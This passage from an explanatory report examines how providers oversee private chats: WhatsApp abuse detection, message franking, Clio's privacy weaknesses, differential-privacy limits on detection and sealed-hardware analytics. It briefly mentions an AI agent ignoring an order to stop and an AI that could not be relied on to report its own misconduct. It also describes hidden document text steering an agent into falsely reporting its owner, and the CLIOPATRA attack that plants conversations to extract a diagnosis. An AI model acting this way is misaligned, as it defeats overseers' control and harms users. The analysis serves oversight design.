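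The absence of an alert is harder to interpret. Suppose one teenager in 1,000 is in acute danger and the alerts catch 60% of such cases. If there is no alert, the risk falls to about one in 2,500, but it was already low. If a parent already had reason to put the risk at one in ten, it would still be about 4% without an alert. The alerts also cover only the linked account, and a teenager can open another.

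Other companies give parents a regular record instead of an alarm. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, offers usage reports, and Meta offers summaries of the topics a teenager has discussed with its AI. The Raine complaint suggests what each kind of record could reveal. It alleges that by March 2025 Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, often past two in the morning, and that 67% of his conversations included mental health themes.

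A usage report would have shown the hours he spent on ChatGPT, but a teenager absorbed in a role-playing game might have the same hours. A topic summary would have shown "mental health", which could also describe psychology homework or a sensible effort to get help. Together they would have given his parents a reason to ask him about the conversations, but wouldn't have shown them ChatGPT's replies.

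## How encrypted messaging services find abuse

WhatsApp can't pass a flagged chat to a reviewer because its staff have no readable copy. With end-to-end encryption, messages are encrypted before they leave the sender's phone, and only the people in the chat have the keys to decrypt them. The service therefore has to look for spammers, fraudsters and child abusers without reading their messages, unless someone in the chat shares them.

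WhatsApp's encryption leaves a good deal of information visible to the company. WhatsApp's *Privacy Policy* lists users' phone numbers and profile names, and its *Key Updates* adds the names, pictures and descriptions of groups. Inc42 lists other details that moderators can reportedly see, such as a phone's network address, unique ID and battery level. ProPublica's *How Facebook Undermines Privacy Protections for Its 2 Billion WhatsApp Users* reports that WhatsApp can also tell who is contacting whom, as a telephone company can, and that it gives metadata to law enforcement agencies. Signal, a rival service, chooses to collect much less, which protects its users from such disclosures but presumably leaves it with fewer ways to find abusers.

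### Registration, sending and complaints

WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019) describes checks at three points in an account's life. At registration, every user needs a working phone number. One SIM card is easy to buy, but thousands are expensive, and some countries require identification to buy one. Software also checks whether someone has recently misused a similar number, and whether suspicious sign-ups have come from the same computer network before.

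Phone companies and regulators can add to these signals. Dunya News' *Meta shuts down 176,000 WhatsApp accounts on PTA's request* (November 2026) reported that Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had closed accounts in Pakistan that used deactivated or recycled phone numbers, a major source of fraud there.

Once an account is active, WhatsApp's software measures how fast the account acts. It automatically bans an account that tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds five minutes after registering, or one that quickly creates dozens of groups. A new account that messages dozens of people who don't have its number is harder to judge, because it may belong to a spammer or to someone telling friends about a new phone. In that case, the software checks how suspicious the registration was.

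One signal of spam is a missing "typing" indicator. WhatsApp shows the indicator while a person writes, but a crude spam program sends messages without ever triggering it. A spammer who reads the paper can make the program trigger it, which may be why the company names only a few of the hundreds of factors it says it uses.

Political campaigns are harder to detect by how fast they send messages, because some send few messages, to a bought list of numbers, in the weeks before a vote. WhatsApp limits how many groups an account can create in a given time, and it may ban an account for suspicious group behaviour even if the account sends few messages.

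The last check uses complaints. When a message arrives from an unknown number, WhatsApp offers buttons to report or block the sender. The software also takes into account how the reporter and the reported person are connected, because acting against any account that reaches a set number of complaints would let a group silence an opponent by reporting him together. A complaint about a stranger's first message counts for more. If the reported person did not start the conversation, WhatsApp looks for signs that the complainants coordinated.

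WhatsApp uses past bans to train its models. If it used to catch a certain kind of spammer after 50 messages, a model trained on how those accounts registered may stop the next one before it sends any. But a model trained to predict bans can also miss the same kinds of abusers WhatsApp missed before, because those it never caught aren't in its examples of abuse. In 2019 the company still wanted a faster way to get examples of abusers it had missed and honest users it had banned.

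### Profile photos and group names

WhatsApp also scans profile photos and other unencrypted material for signs of child abuse. WhatsApp says this leads to more than 300,000 bans a month for suspected sharing of child abuse material. The figure appears in *Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021), a review of moderation on encrypted services for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit.

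This catches people who advertise, but the software would find nothing suspicious in a group called "Family photos" with a picture of a beach. WhatsApp could also miss groups that advertised openly. An earlier investigation, NDTV's *WhatsApp's Child Porn Problem*, describes groups with up to 256 members that campaigners could identify from explicit pictures or names, including the abbreviation "cp". Several were still active weeks after the campaigners had told Facebook about them.

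### What the ban figures show

In early 2019 WhatsApp was banning over two million accounts a month for bulk or automated messaging, out of 1.5 billion monthly users. It made about 20% of the bans at registration. Over 75% of the banned accounts had no recent user report against them, so most of the bans relied on metadata.

More recent figures come from the monthly reports that India's rules require. The table uses totals from Onmanorama's *WhatsApp bans over 97 lakh accounts in India during February* (2025), NDTV's *WhatsApp Suspends Over 9.8 Million Accounts In India In June* and Republic World's *WhatsApp’s Crackdown Intensifies*.

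| Month, India only | Accounts banned | Banned before any user report |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 9.78 million | 1.42 million (15%) |
| June 2025 | Over 9.8 million | 1.98 million (20%) |
| April 2026 | 5.47 million | 1.35 million (25%) |

The 2019 figure of 75% and the Indian figure of 25% measure different things, so they don't show that detection without reports has fallen. The 2019 figure covers only bulk or automated messaging, worldwide, and counts accounts with no *recent* report. The Indian figure counts accounts banned before *any* report. An account that somebody reported a year before it was banned could therefore count toward the first figure but not the second.

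The fall in Indian bans between June 2025 and April 2026 is just as hard to interpret, because a count of bans doesn't measure the detection rate or the precision. Spammers may have given up or learned to avoid detection.

Appeals are weak evidence of how many bans were correct. Republic World reports 9,421 appeals against bans through the formal complaints process in April 2026, or fewer than two for every 1,000 bans that month. But many honest users may have taken a new number instead of appealing, and others may not have known about the process. In August 2026, users in India and elsewhere found their accounts under review. WhatsApp acknowledged that it can make mistakes but didn't specify what had triggered the reviews, according to Hindustan Times' *WhatsApp reacts as multiple accounts, including in India, put under review* (2026).

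Fraud within a conversation requires slower work. In a "digital arrest" scam, the caller pretends to be a police officer or judge and demands money from a frightened victim. The scammers do not need to send messages in bulk, since one victim can be worth hours of work. The Pioneer's *WhatsApp Bans 9,400 Accounts in India Over Digital Arrest Scams* describes a 12-week investigation that WhatsApp began with several government bodies in January 2026. It led to about 110 bans a day, compared with about 180,000 a day for all WhatsApp bans in India that April.

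Meta has reported larger totals for sextortion, in which someone obtains a sexual image and threatens to publish it. Meta (2026) announced in December that it had worked with law enforcement to remove over 1.8 million suspected sextortion accounts in three months. The total covers all of the company's platforms, so it doesn't show how well Meta can find sextortion in encrypted chats.

### Which abuses each method finds

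Between April and June 2021, Riana Pfefferkorn of the Stanford Internet Observatory asked online services how they detect 12 kinds of abuse. *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* (Pfefferkorn, 2022) analyses 13 responses from 11 organisations. The services covered include WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and a hobby site with about 2,000 active users a month.

Nine of the 13 used metadata against abuse. All nine used it to find spam and bots, and eight to find child abuse imagery, but only two used it to find hate speech and one to find self-harm. Pfefferkorn also asked all 13 which method they found most useful for each kind of abuse. The table shows some of the answers and leaves out respondents who didn't know or didn't answer.

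| Abuse | Automated scanning of content | Metadata | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse imagery | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Grooming and other child exploitation | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bots | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Phishing and malware | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Harassment and threats | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 0 | 6 |

The three smallest services affect these totals because they all preferred user reports for bots, which makes sense for a site where a moderator knows many of the members. Among the ten large services, metadata came first for both bots and spam, though with only three votes for each.

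Child abuse imagery is the clear exception. Services can compare each file with a database of fingerprints (hashes) of images that people have already confirmed as illegal. This needs little judgement, because such a picture is illegal whoever sends it, whereas a threatening sentence may be a joke or a song lyric. Many recipients also want the images and won't report them. Pfefferkorn could only speculate about the reasons, since the survey didn't ask for them. Matching finds only known images, and grooming leaves no file to match. The services were almost evenly divided on how best to find grooming.

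Metadata can still help find abuse imagery once an investigator has a starting point. A former Yahoo employee told Pfefferkorn that the company checked which other groups the members of confirmed abuse groups belonged to, and sent those groups to moderators. Abuse groups also had different patterns of use from groups sharing adult pornography.

The survey recorded opinions and did not measure detection rates. It didn't define "most useful", it relied heavily on Pfefferkorn's professional contacts, and companies that publicly defend encryption have a reason to praise methods that still work with it. Even so, several respondents scan content and could have said that scanning was best for everything. Pfefferkorn infers that encryption would hinder detection of child abuse imagery the most, and detection of harassment or hate speech much less.

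User reports have their own faults. Twelve of the services had a reporting tool inside the product, but only eight of those let people report child abuse imagery, and only seven let them report self-harm. Pfefferkorn also cites a trial at Twitter in which only about 10% of misinformation reports justified action, compared with 20% to 30% for other subjects. These rates are low, but even 10% is well above the 0.9% precision of the classifier in the hypothetical AI service.

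### Proving what someone sent

Kamara and colleagues assessed methods by whether they are compatible with the promise that only the people in a chat can read it, which is a stricter test than usefulness. User reports and metadata analysis did best. User reports don't break the promise because someone entitled to read the message chooses to disclose it. Analysing metadata can still expose private facts, so they recommend doing it on the user's own phone where possible.

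A service that can't read messages needs some way to check a report, since anyone can fake a screenshot. *Message franking* provides one. In outline, it works like this:

1. The sender's phone picks a random key for the message and computes a seal, using a function H. The seal reveals nothing without the key, and nobody can find a different message that fits it.

   seal = H(key, message)

2. The phone encrypts the message and the key together, and sends the seal alongside them.

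3. The server can't read the message, but it stamps the seal, using a secret that only it knows.

   stamp = H(server's secret, seal, sender, recipient, time)

4. The recipient's phone decrypts the message and recomputes the seal. If the two seals differ, it rejects the message.

To report a message, the recipient sends the service the message, its key, the seal and the stamp. The service repeats both calculations. If the results match the seal and the stamp, they prove that the sender sent the message. Each message has its own key, so the service still can't read the rest of the conversation. If the man who is defrauding the widow writes to her through a service with franking, she can prove that he asked for money and still keep private what she told him about her late husband.

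Facebook built franking into Messenger's encrypted chats. WhatsApp and Signal instead use a protocol designed for deniability: the recipient can be sure who wrote a message but can't prove it to anyone else. This protects people whose former friends want to expose their private remarks. It also makes false reports harder to disprove, so WhatsApp's checks on the relationship between accounts matter more.

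Tracing extends franking to every earlier sender of a forwarded message. The review by Kamara and colleagues rejects it because one person's report could expose 999 earlier recipients without their consent. India's 2021 rules require large services to identify a message's original sender. The review objects that this also breaks the chat's privacy and that the term "originator" is ambiguous.

### After Messenger's encryption

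Meta began encrypting personal chats on Messenger by default in December 2023. Companies in the United States report apparent child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, so its totals allow a rough comparison of reporting before and after the change. The Center received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, a fall of 43%.

More than half of that fall came from a change in counting that let companies bundle many tips about one viral incident into a single report. When the Center counted the separate incidents inside the bundles, the 2024 figure rose to 29.2 million, which leaves a fall of 7 million, or 19%.

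Child-safety groups had warned that encryption would cause such a loss. Meta responds that it has other ways to protect children. Its *Tech advancements and accountability* describes an approach of "prevent, control and respond", which the company adapts to each product. A company can find some offenders through public profiles, suspicious contacts and user reports without opening a message.

Both sides can find support in the totals because reports show what was detected rather than how much abuse occurred. Mayer (2019) noted in *Content Moderation for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* that nobody knew how much of the rise in reports came from more crime and how much from better detection. The totals also combine reports from many companies, and thousands of reports may concern one old video that people share in outrage.

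Some loss of detection is nearly certain, since Meta's servers can't match images they can't read. The totals don't show how many children this affected. Figures for Messenger alone, broken down by type of abuse and by the number of victims police then identified, would give a much better estimate. In 2022, Pfefferkorn asked companies to publish data from before and after a move to encryption.

### Scanning before encryption

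Some governments want services to scan anyway. The usual proposal is client-side scanning, in which the app checks an image on the user's phone before encrypting it. Apple announced such a system in August 2021 but paused it within weeks, after protests. Two Princeton researchers who had built a similar system concluded that theirs was dangerous.

Critics object that the software compares pictures with whatever list someone gives it. A list of banned political cartoons would work the same way as a list of child abuse images, and users can't tell which one is on their phone. Supporters see the drop in reports as a reason to accept this risk, and Pfefferkorn's respondents found scanning most useful for child abuse imagery. The case for scanning is much weaker for terrorism or hate speech, where the meaning of a message depends on context.

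In 2022 the European Commission proposed orders that could have forced services to scan private messages. In November 2025 the member states dropped compulsory scanning from their joint position and backed a permanent right to scan voluntarily. Companies had been relying on a temporary exemption from EU privacy law, which was due to expire on 3 April 2026. A provider that plans to scan messages in Europe should confirm its legal basis first.

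Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use accredited technology to detect child abuse material, including in private messages. The government kept this power in the Act but told Parliament that Ofcom would use it only where technically feasible. Opponents doubt that any technology can scan encrypted chats and keep them private.

### Reporting a conversation with an AI

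Messaging services can catch spam from metadata because spammers have to repeat themselves. They learn of harm inside a private exchange mostly because one participant objects. That works on WhatsApp because the fraudster and the victim are both in the chat and want different things, but a conversation with an AI system may have nobody who would object.

| Who is harmed | Will the user report it? |
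|---|---|
| Someone outside the conversation, such as the widow | No, the user wanted the help |
| A user who has come to believe a delusion | Unlikely, since the user thinks the AI is right |
| A user who received a wrong dose | Only after learning that it was wrong |
| A company whose agent ignored an order to stop | Probably, once someone notices the missing files |

A report button would help most with the cases in the last row. The form should let people report what the AI did, not only offensive text, since Pfefferkorn found that services often leave out relevant kinds of abuse. A report button looks less promising for the second row, since such users still gave their conversations high ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study.

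The widow can complain to the dating site, which can close the man's account there but not his account with the AI provider. Even a franked message proves only who sent it. If the site shared the text with AI providers, a provider that still had the conversation could search for that text, but an exact-match search would miss it if the man had changed a few words.

The AI system reads the whole conversation, so it could report concerns to the provider's reviewers itself, under the same escalation rules as any other flag. But if it reported just 0.1% of the hypothetical service's harmless conversations, it would make 1,000 false reports a day, against at most 100 true ones. People could also deliberately trigger false reports about each other, much as WhatsApp users can organise false complaints. For instance, someone could hide text in a document that makes an agent report its owner.

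A deeper problem is that people who want to ask about suicidal thoughts or a violent husband may not trust an assistant that might tell others, and so may stay silent. A friend who reports a message makes a personal choice and can answer for it, whereas an assistant that a company has built to report is closer to client-side scanning, even though it takes part in the chat. The assistant also could not be relied on to report its own misconduct. Sending reports to trained reviewers, under rules that users know in advance, is easier to defend than sending them straight to the police.

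Franking could help with a narrower problem. When a customer with zero data retention submits a conversation to contest an alert, the provider can't tell whether someone has edited it. The provider could keep a numbered seal for each conversation and give the customer the key. An altered transcript wouldn't match its seal, and a gap in the numbers would reveal a missing transcript. But the provider couldn't make the customer hand anything over, and the seal would be useless if the customer had deleted the text.

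## Keeping summaries private, and what that costs in detection

Providers give overseers summaries and clusters instead of conversations to protect users, but these records can also reveal private facts. The strongest known protection sets a mathematical limit on how much a record can reveal about any one conversation, which also limits how much an overseer can learn from it about a harmful conversation.

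### Titles sent to advertising companies

Most chatbots give each conversation a short title that sums up what the user asked. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) checked whether advertising and analytics companies receive those titles. In May 2026 they typed set questions into the websites of 42 chatbots, 25 of them general and the rest for education, health or law, and recorded what their browser sent to these companies. Twenty-one sites sent the conversation's title, and nine sent the user's exact words, including a health question about anxiety and a legal one about immigration status.

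The cause was mostly ordinary tracking scripts, which report the title of whatever page a visitor opens. On a chatbot's site, that title summarizes a private request. Nineteen of the 21 sites also sent the user's email address, sometimes as a hash, and at 15 of them a single company received both the title and the address. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent them together to Meta and ByteDance.

The researchers used free accounts and accepted every cookie request, so a more careful user might leak less data. They also could not see what the recipients did with the data. ChatGPT and Grok removed their trackers before the study's second stage. An overseer asking who can see a provider's summaries should also ask who can see its conversation titles, because a company may restrict access to its safety records and still let advertisers' software read the title of every conversation, which is itself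 a summary.

### Quotations and names

Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, tested the effect of quoting conversations in published cluster descriptions. He planted fake email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in a set of 3,000 invented conversations and then clustered them. Of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings, 50 had descriptions that exposed at least one. This high rate was almost inevitable, since each conversation had a 60% chance of containing a planted string. Descriptions built from common keywords avoid the problem because they copy no sentences.

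Mehta then published only clusters of at least 25 conversations and had software delete anything that looked like an email address, a phone number or a planted string. Nothing leaked, but the software was set up to recognize the planted strings, so the result is little evidence that these steps would protect secrets without a fixed format.

The number of published clusters also fell from 54 to 32. The 22 missing clusters held only 7% of the planted strings, so they were probably small. The map still covered most of the traffic, but an overseer would have lost 41% of its topics. A rare harm is more likely to be in a small cluster than a large one.

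Clio's instructions tell the model to leave out names, which works only if the model recognises them as names. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected about 12,000 rare but real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, company, mineral, syndrome or bacterium. When they ran Clio's published prompts on Claude models, an average of 3.9% of summaries kept the rare name, rising to 18.2% when the user's message also contained an instruction to the assistant about the name. Common names were kept about 7.6% of the time with or without such an instruction, and most of these were names such as Austin and Virginia that are also places.

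These failures affect only the first barrier. A name in one conversation's summary would still have to reach a cluster's description and pass the privacy check. Full transcripts are riskier because they go through none of these steps. Northeastern University (2026) reports that one of its professors, Tianshi Li, used an off-the-shelf language model to identify some of the people in 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had anonymised and published.

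### An attack with planted conversations

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested in *CLIOPATRA* whether an outsider could make Clio reveal private information about a chosen person. They built a local copy of the system and used 100 invented medical chats as targets, mixing each one with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. The attacker knew the person's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of possible diseases. The attacker then planted conversations designed to join the target's cluster and make the cluster's published description name the disease.

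A language model that saw only the known facts guessed the disease correctly 22% of the time. The table shows how well the attack worked when Clio ran on four families of models.

| Models running Clio | Correct, with a guess when the clusters gave no answer | Clusters gave an answer | Those answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 37% | 20% | 100% |
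| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The middle column matters most to a victim because it counts the cases in which a blackmailer could be almost certain. The paper's headline figure of 65% is for Qwen. Clio's prompts were written for Claude, and Anthropic runs Clio on Claude, so 17% is more relevant.

The attack also succeeds less often as the dataset grows. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the clusters revealed the disease for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Even in the largest set, every answer the attack gave was correct.

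Clio's minimum cluster size did not stop the attack because it only works if the other members of a cluster are unrelated people, and an attacker can supply those members. Annamalai and colleagues also ran the automated privacy check on 163 descriptions that had revealed a disease, and it rejected none of them. It gave more than half the top score, on the grounds that age, gender and a common illness don't identify anyone. Those details wouldn't identify the person to a stranger, but they could to a colleague who already knows the person's age and has noticed the symptoms.

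### Whether the attack is practical

When the researchers reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and listed protections it was exploring, such as better filtering of sensitive details. Its August 2026 threat model discusses planted conversations, though it doesn't name CLIOPATRA, and calls the difficulty of such an attack "far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic argues that an attacker would not know a study's question or dates, because Anthropic publishes them only afterwards. The planted conversations would also have to survive random sampling and then get past automated and human review.

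Random sampling is the best of these defences. Suppose the hypothetical service samples 250,000 of a month's 30 million conversations. A target's conversation then has a one in 120 chance of being in the sample, and no amount of planting can raise it. If the attack worked on 2% of sampled conversations, its overall chance of success would be one in 6,000. The risk is higher for a patient who discusses the same illness in 50 conversations.

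Anthropic also had the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London test the clusters from its pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify users or otherwise break the threat model. It identified no users, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic doesn't count that as a breach of privacy, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which will also hide more small groups of abusers.

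Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit doesn't rule out their attack. The Imperial team worked from finished clusters and planted nothing. In outside studies, the researchers and anyone they tell also know the question and the dates in advance. Anthropic's threat model considers a malicious researcher, but only one who might hide a harmful request in the study's design. Volume isn't an obstacle for every attacker either, since the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described involved 16 million exchanges.

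The audit is good evidence that the clusters Anthropic published are safe for ordinary users, but it doesn't show what a determined insider could have done before they were published. Nobody has shown that the attack works on the live system. In *Research highlight*, the privacy consultant Ted criticised Anthropic for claiming privacy without specifying which attackers it meant. He conceded that Clio might not need a mathematical guarantee, partly because the company probably wasn't sharing the data publicly. Anthropic has since defined its attackers, but it has also started publishing the data.

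Privacy reviews also made the outside studies less accurate. Anthropic's staff refine their questions over several weeks of trial runs, but each new dataset for an outside group would have needed another review. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some questions that worked on the public test chats produced misleading categories when run on Claude users' conversations.

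### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend on a model recognising what is private. *Differential privacy* instead limits how much any one conversation can change the published record, whatever the conversation contains. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use the standard definition:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

M is the software that produces the record, and it must include some randomness. The datasets x and x′ are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. E is any set of possible outputs, such as all those that mention poison. The inequality has to hold for every E and with the two datasets in either order.

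With ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding one conversation can make any output at most e (about 2.72) times as likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy, but at ε = 0 the record is useless because the conversations have no effect on it. The second parameter, δ, is an allowance, often one in 100,000 or less, for rare outputs that break the limit.

Software usually meets the definition by adding random noise to counts. For a single count with ε = 1, it can add a random whole number, positive or negative, where each step further from zero is 2.72 times less likely. The published count is within two of the true one 93% of the time. Noise this small makes no practical difference to a cluster of 3,140 love letters, but it can hide a single request about poison.

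Anything computed from a private output is equally private, so a model can rewrite the results freely. But the ε values of separate reports on the same data add up, so a provider that answers ten questions at ε = 1 has used a total ε of 10.

### The most an overseer can detect

The definition also limits alarms. Let E be all the outputs that would make an overseer raise an alarm. The probability of E with the harmful conversation in the data is the detection rate, and the probability without it is the false positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

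detection rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With ε = 1, δ near zero and a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate is at most 2.7%. This limit holds for every possible alarm rule, so a better model or analyst cannot exceed it. If the chance that the conversation was in the data was one in 10,000 before the alarm, the alarm can raise it to only about one in 3,700.

A blackmailer who wants to know whether a particular patient's chat is in the data faces the same limit. The definition applies to every conversation, so it cannot protect the patient's chat without also protecting a poisoner's.

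The limit weakens quickly when several conversations are related. Adding five conversations means applying the inequality five times, so ε = 1 becomes ε = 5. Since e⁵ is about 148, a false positive rate of 1% would allow a detection rate of up to 148%, so the inequality no longer limits detection.

Suppose an overseer sees the noisy daily count for the label "asks how to poison someone", which is normally zero, and raises an alarm when the published count is four or more. With the noise described above, the chances are as follows.

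| True number of conversations | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 9.9% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 4 | 73% |
| 5 | 90% |

A noisy count can therefore work well for a recurring harm if the overseer already has a label for it and harmless conversations rarely get that label.

It also matters whether the guarantee covers one conversation or everything from one user. The next table gives the highest possible detection rates with ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 1%.

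| What is in the data | Guarantee per conversation | Guarantee per user |
|---|---|---|
| One dangerous question | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Five conversations by one fraudster | No limit | 2.7% |
| One conversation from each of five accounts | No limit | No limit |

Under a privacy guarantee that covers each conversation separately, a persistent fraudster may still be detectable, but a patient who has five conversations about the same illness is protected just as little. A guarantee that covers all of a user's conversations together protects the patient but also hides the fraudster, unless he spreads his work over several accounts.

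### Private clusters in Urania

Urania, a system from Google Research, applies differential privacy to the kind of clustering that Clio does. It works in five steps:

1. As in Clio, software turns a summary of each conversation into an embedding.
2. A private version of k-means, which includes noise, produces only the positions of the cluster centres. Software then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre internally.
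3. Software adds noise to each cluster's size and drops clusters that fall below a threshold.
4. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Software counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise and keeps the most common.
5. Another model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone.

The last model never sees a conversation, so a planted instruction cannot make it repeat a patient's diagnosis. The fixed list also stops anyone from extracting a name or phone number that isn't on it.

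Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's results. The ε in the table is the total for clustering, keyword counts, cluster sizes and the keyword list.

| Total ε | Most that one conversation can multiply an output's probability | Clusters | Topics kept |
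|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy limit | No limit | Not given | 91% |
| 17 | 24 million | About 3,700 | 72% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | About 3,300 | 46% |
| 8 | 3,000 | Not given | 27% |
| 5 | 148 | About 300 | 8% |

Even at the strictest privacy setting, the inequality doesn't restrict detection at a 1% false positive rate, yet Urania lost 92% of the topics. An overseer may therefore lose far more to the noise than the formal limit requires. The researchers don't know which topics disappeared, but they suspect that the private clustering leaves out certain kinds of conversation. Small topics are the most likely to disappear, because noise affects small counts most.

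Clio can describe a scam that nobody has seen before, but Urania can describe it only with words already on its fixed keyword list. An overseer could add words such as "poison" or "ransom" by hand. This would not weaken users' privacy, because the words would not come from their conversations.

Urania did better when models compared its descriptions with the non-private ones: the models preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. But both kinds averaged below 1.4 when a model scored them separately from 1 to 5, so even the preferred descriptions were poor.

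In *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, Knop and Liu (2025) test how much the noise protects people in practice by trying to tell whether a particular conversation was in the data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the non-private version. Because the attack barely worked even on the non-private version, its low score against Urania is weak evidence that the noise protects people.

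CLIOPATRA is a harder test. Its attack gave correct answers 100% of the time against Clio, but only 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the models, against a version of Urania with ε = 25 and the possible diseases as its keywords. The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in a description, so the attacker could no longer rely on the descriptions. At ε = 50, the attack was correct 58% to 100% of the time. In theory, an ε of 25 guarantees almost no privacy, since it allows a 72-billion-fold change in the probability of an output, but it still made this attack much less useful.

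Urania's guarantee covers one conversation. Liu and colleagues describe a guarantee for all of a user's conversations as an open problem.

### Sealed hardware

Differential privacy limits what a provider publishes, but users still have to trust the provider's staff not to look at the data beforehand. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google reduces the need for that trust. Google's system runs in *trusted execution environments*, processors that encrypt a program's memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. These processors can also produce a signed proof of which program they are running.

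Before uploading any data, a phone encrypts it and attaches an access policy that lists the programs that may process it and the privacy settings they must use. A key service, itself running in sealed hardware, gives the decryption key only to programs on that list. Google publishes the code and records the key service and the policies in a public log. Outsiders can build the program from the published code and check that it matches the one in the log, without Google's help.

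Google uses the system for Recorder, its voice-recording app for Pixel phones, with users who agreed to share data. A small language model inside the hardware sorts transcripts into topics, and only noisy totals come out. Analysts can change the question at any time. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains that even a question designed to single out one user would not reveal that person, because the noise protects the totals whatever the question is.

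Tandon's Google slides for *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* mark the labels "reminder" and "business meeting" for release but withhold "alien encounter" because it is too rare. A label for poisoning would probably be withheld for the same reason, so an overseer would not see it.

Google's accounts differ on what the guarantee covers. Lagzdin and Ramage call it "user-level", with ε = 1, but the technical paper says it covers a single upload from a device. The two agree only if each user's device uploads once per report. Someone who uploads five times gets weaker protection, as in the earlier example of five conversations.

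Cheu and colleagues warn that, despite the seal, the length of encrypted data, the timing of programs and their patterns of memory use can still leak information. The design also assumes that the chip's manufacturer isn't working with the provider. According to Tandon, one batch handles up to about 100,000 inputs with a small model, and larger models are hard to run at that scale. Even with a small model, the hypothetical service would need at least ten batches a day.

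### Privacy only for the innocent

Differential privacy conflicts with detection because it protects everyone equally. *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) weakens that requirement by protecting everyone in a network except targets, such as terrorists. Investigators don't know at first who the targets are, but they can find out whether any one person is a target through a costly investigation.

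The search starts from a known target and works like telephone contact chaining, except that it investigates each contact and continues only from those who turn out to be targets. This stage needs no noise, because the targets it finds depend only on links between targets. When it finds no more, the software scores everyone else by how closely they are connected to the known targets, adds noise to the scores, and investigates people in order of their noisy scores until it finds a new target. The noise is large enough to hide the effect of any one innocent person's contacts.

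The guarantee protects a person and all of their links from being revealed to anyone who sees the final list of targets. If a provider published or acted on a list of banned accounts, nobody could learn much from it about which cards or networks an innocent user shared with those accounts. In tests on two large social networks, the private search found almost as many targets as the ordinary one.

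The method doesn't protect innocent people from the investigators, who hold the whole network and may examine many people before they find a target. It also needs a known starting point and assumes that each investigation gives the right answer, so it suits a search for a banned fraudster's other accounts better than a search for an unknown harm.

Another approach gives unusual records less protection. Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya call their version *sensitive privacy*. It protects a record that is normal, or would be after small changes to the data, but allows software to identify one that clearly stands out. *DPOAD* (2022) describes a related method in which data owners and an analyst exchange noisy data and anomaly scores, then use the results to reduce privacy for anomalies while preserving it for normal records. Both methods apply protection to records, so whether it covers a conversation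 or a user depends on what the provider puts in each record.

These methods suit harms that look unusual, such as an account sending several requests a second. They would fully protect the man defrauding the widow, because his letters look like thousands of others, and they might expose someone with a rare disease. Kearns and colleagues remove a person's protection only if an investigation has found them to be a target, which is much easier to justify than removing it because they are unusual.

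### Alarms from inside sealed hardware

A provider could also keep the conversations sealed and let a program inside the hardware send out individual alarms. So far Google has used its system mainly for noisy totals, but an access policy could permit alarms too. For example, one model could read each conversation and a second could check anything alarming. The program would then release only the account number, the type of harm and the messages that support the alarm, and users could verify that staff can read nothing else.

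These alarms would not be differentially private, since their purpose is to reveal one person's conversation. The choice of question would matter much more than it does in Recorder, where Google's access policies don't fix the question because the noise makes any question safe. With alarms, an employee who changed "Is this person planning violence?" to "Is this person criticising the company?" would receive the names of critics. The policy would therefore have to fix the exact prompt and threshold. The provider could keep the prompt secret from abusers by publishing only its hash and letting an independent auditor read the text.

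False alarms would expose innocent people's conversations. In the hypothetical service, a classifier with a 1% false positive rate would release 9,999 harmless conversations a day. The key service already keeps tamper-resistant records of how often programs have used each upload, and a similar record could be used to cap releases at, say, 50 a day. The program would have to release the most serious cases instead of the earliest, or an abuser could use up the day's limit with decoys before starting the actual abuse.

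## Measuring what the overseer misses

A provider can't tell from its flags alone how many harmful conversations went unflagged. Several methods can estimate that number, but most require someone to read at least a few real conversations, which privacy rules may forbid.

### Planting known cases

In a planted-case test, a tester writes harmful conversations, sends them through the service like ordinary traffic, and counts how many the overseer misses. If the true miss rate is m and the tests are independent, then

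chance of no misses in n tests = (1 − m)ⁿ

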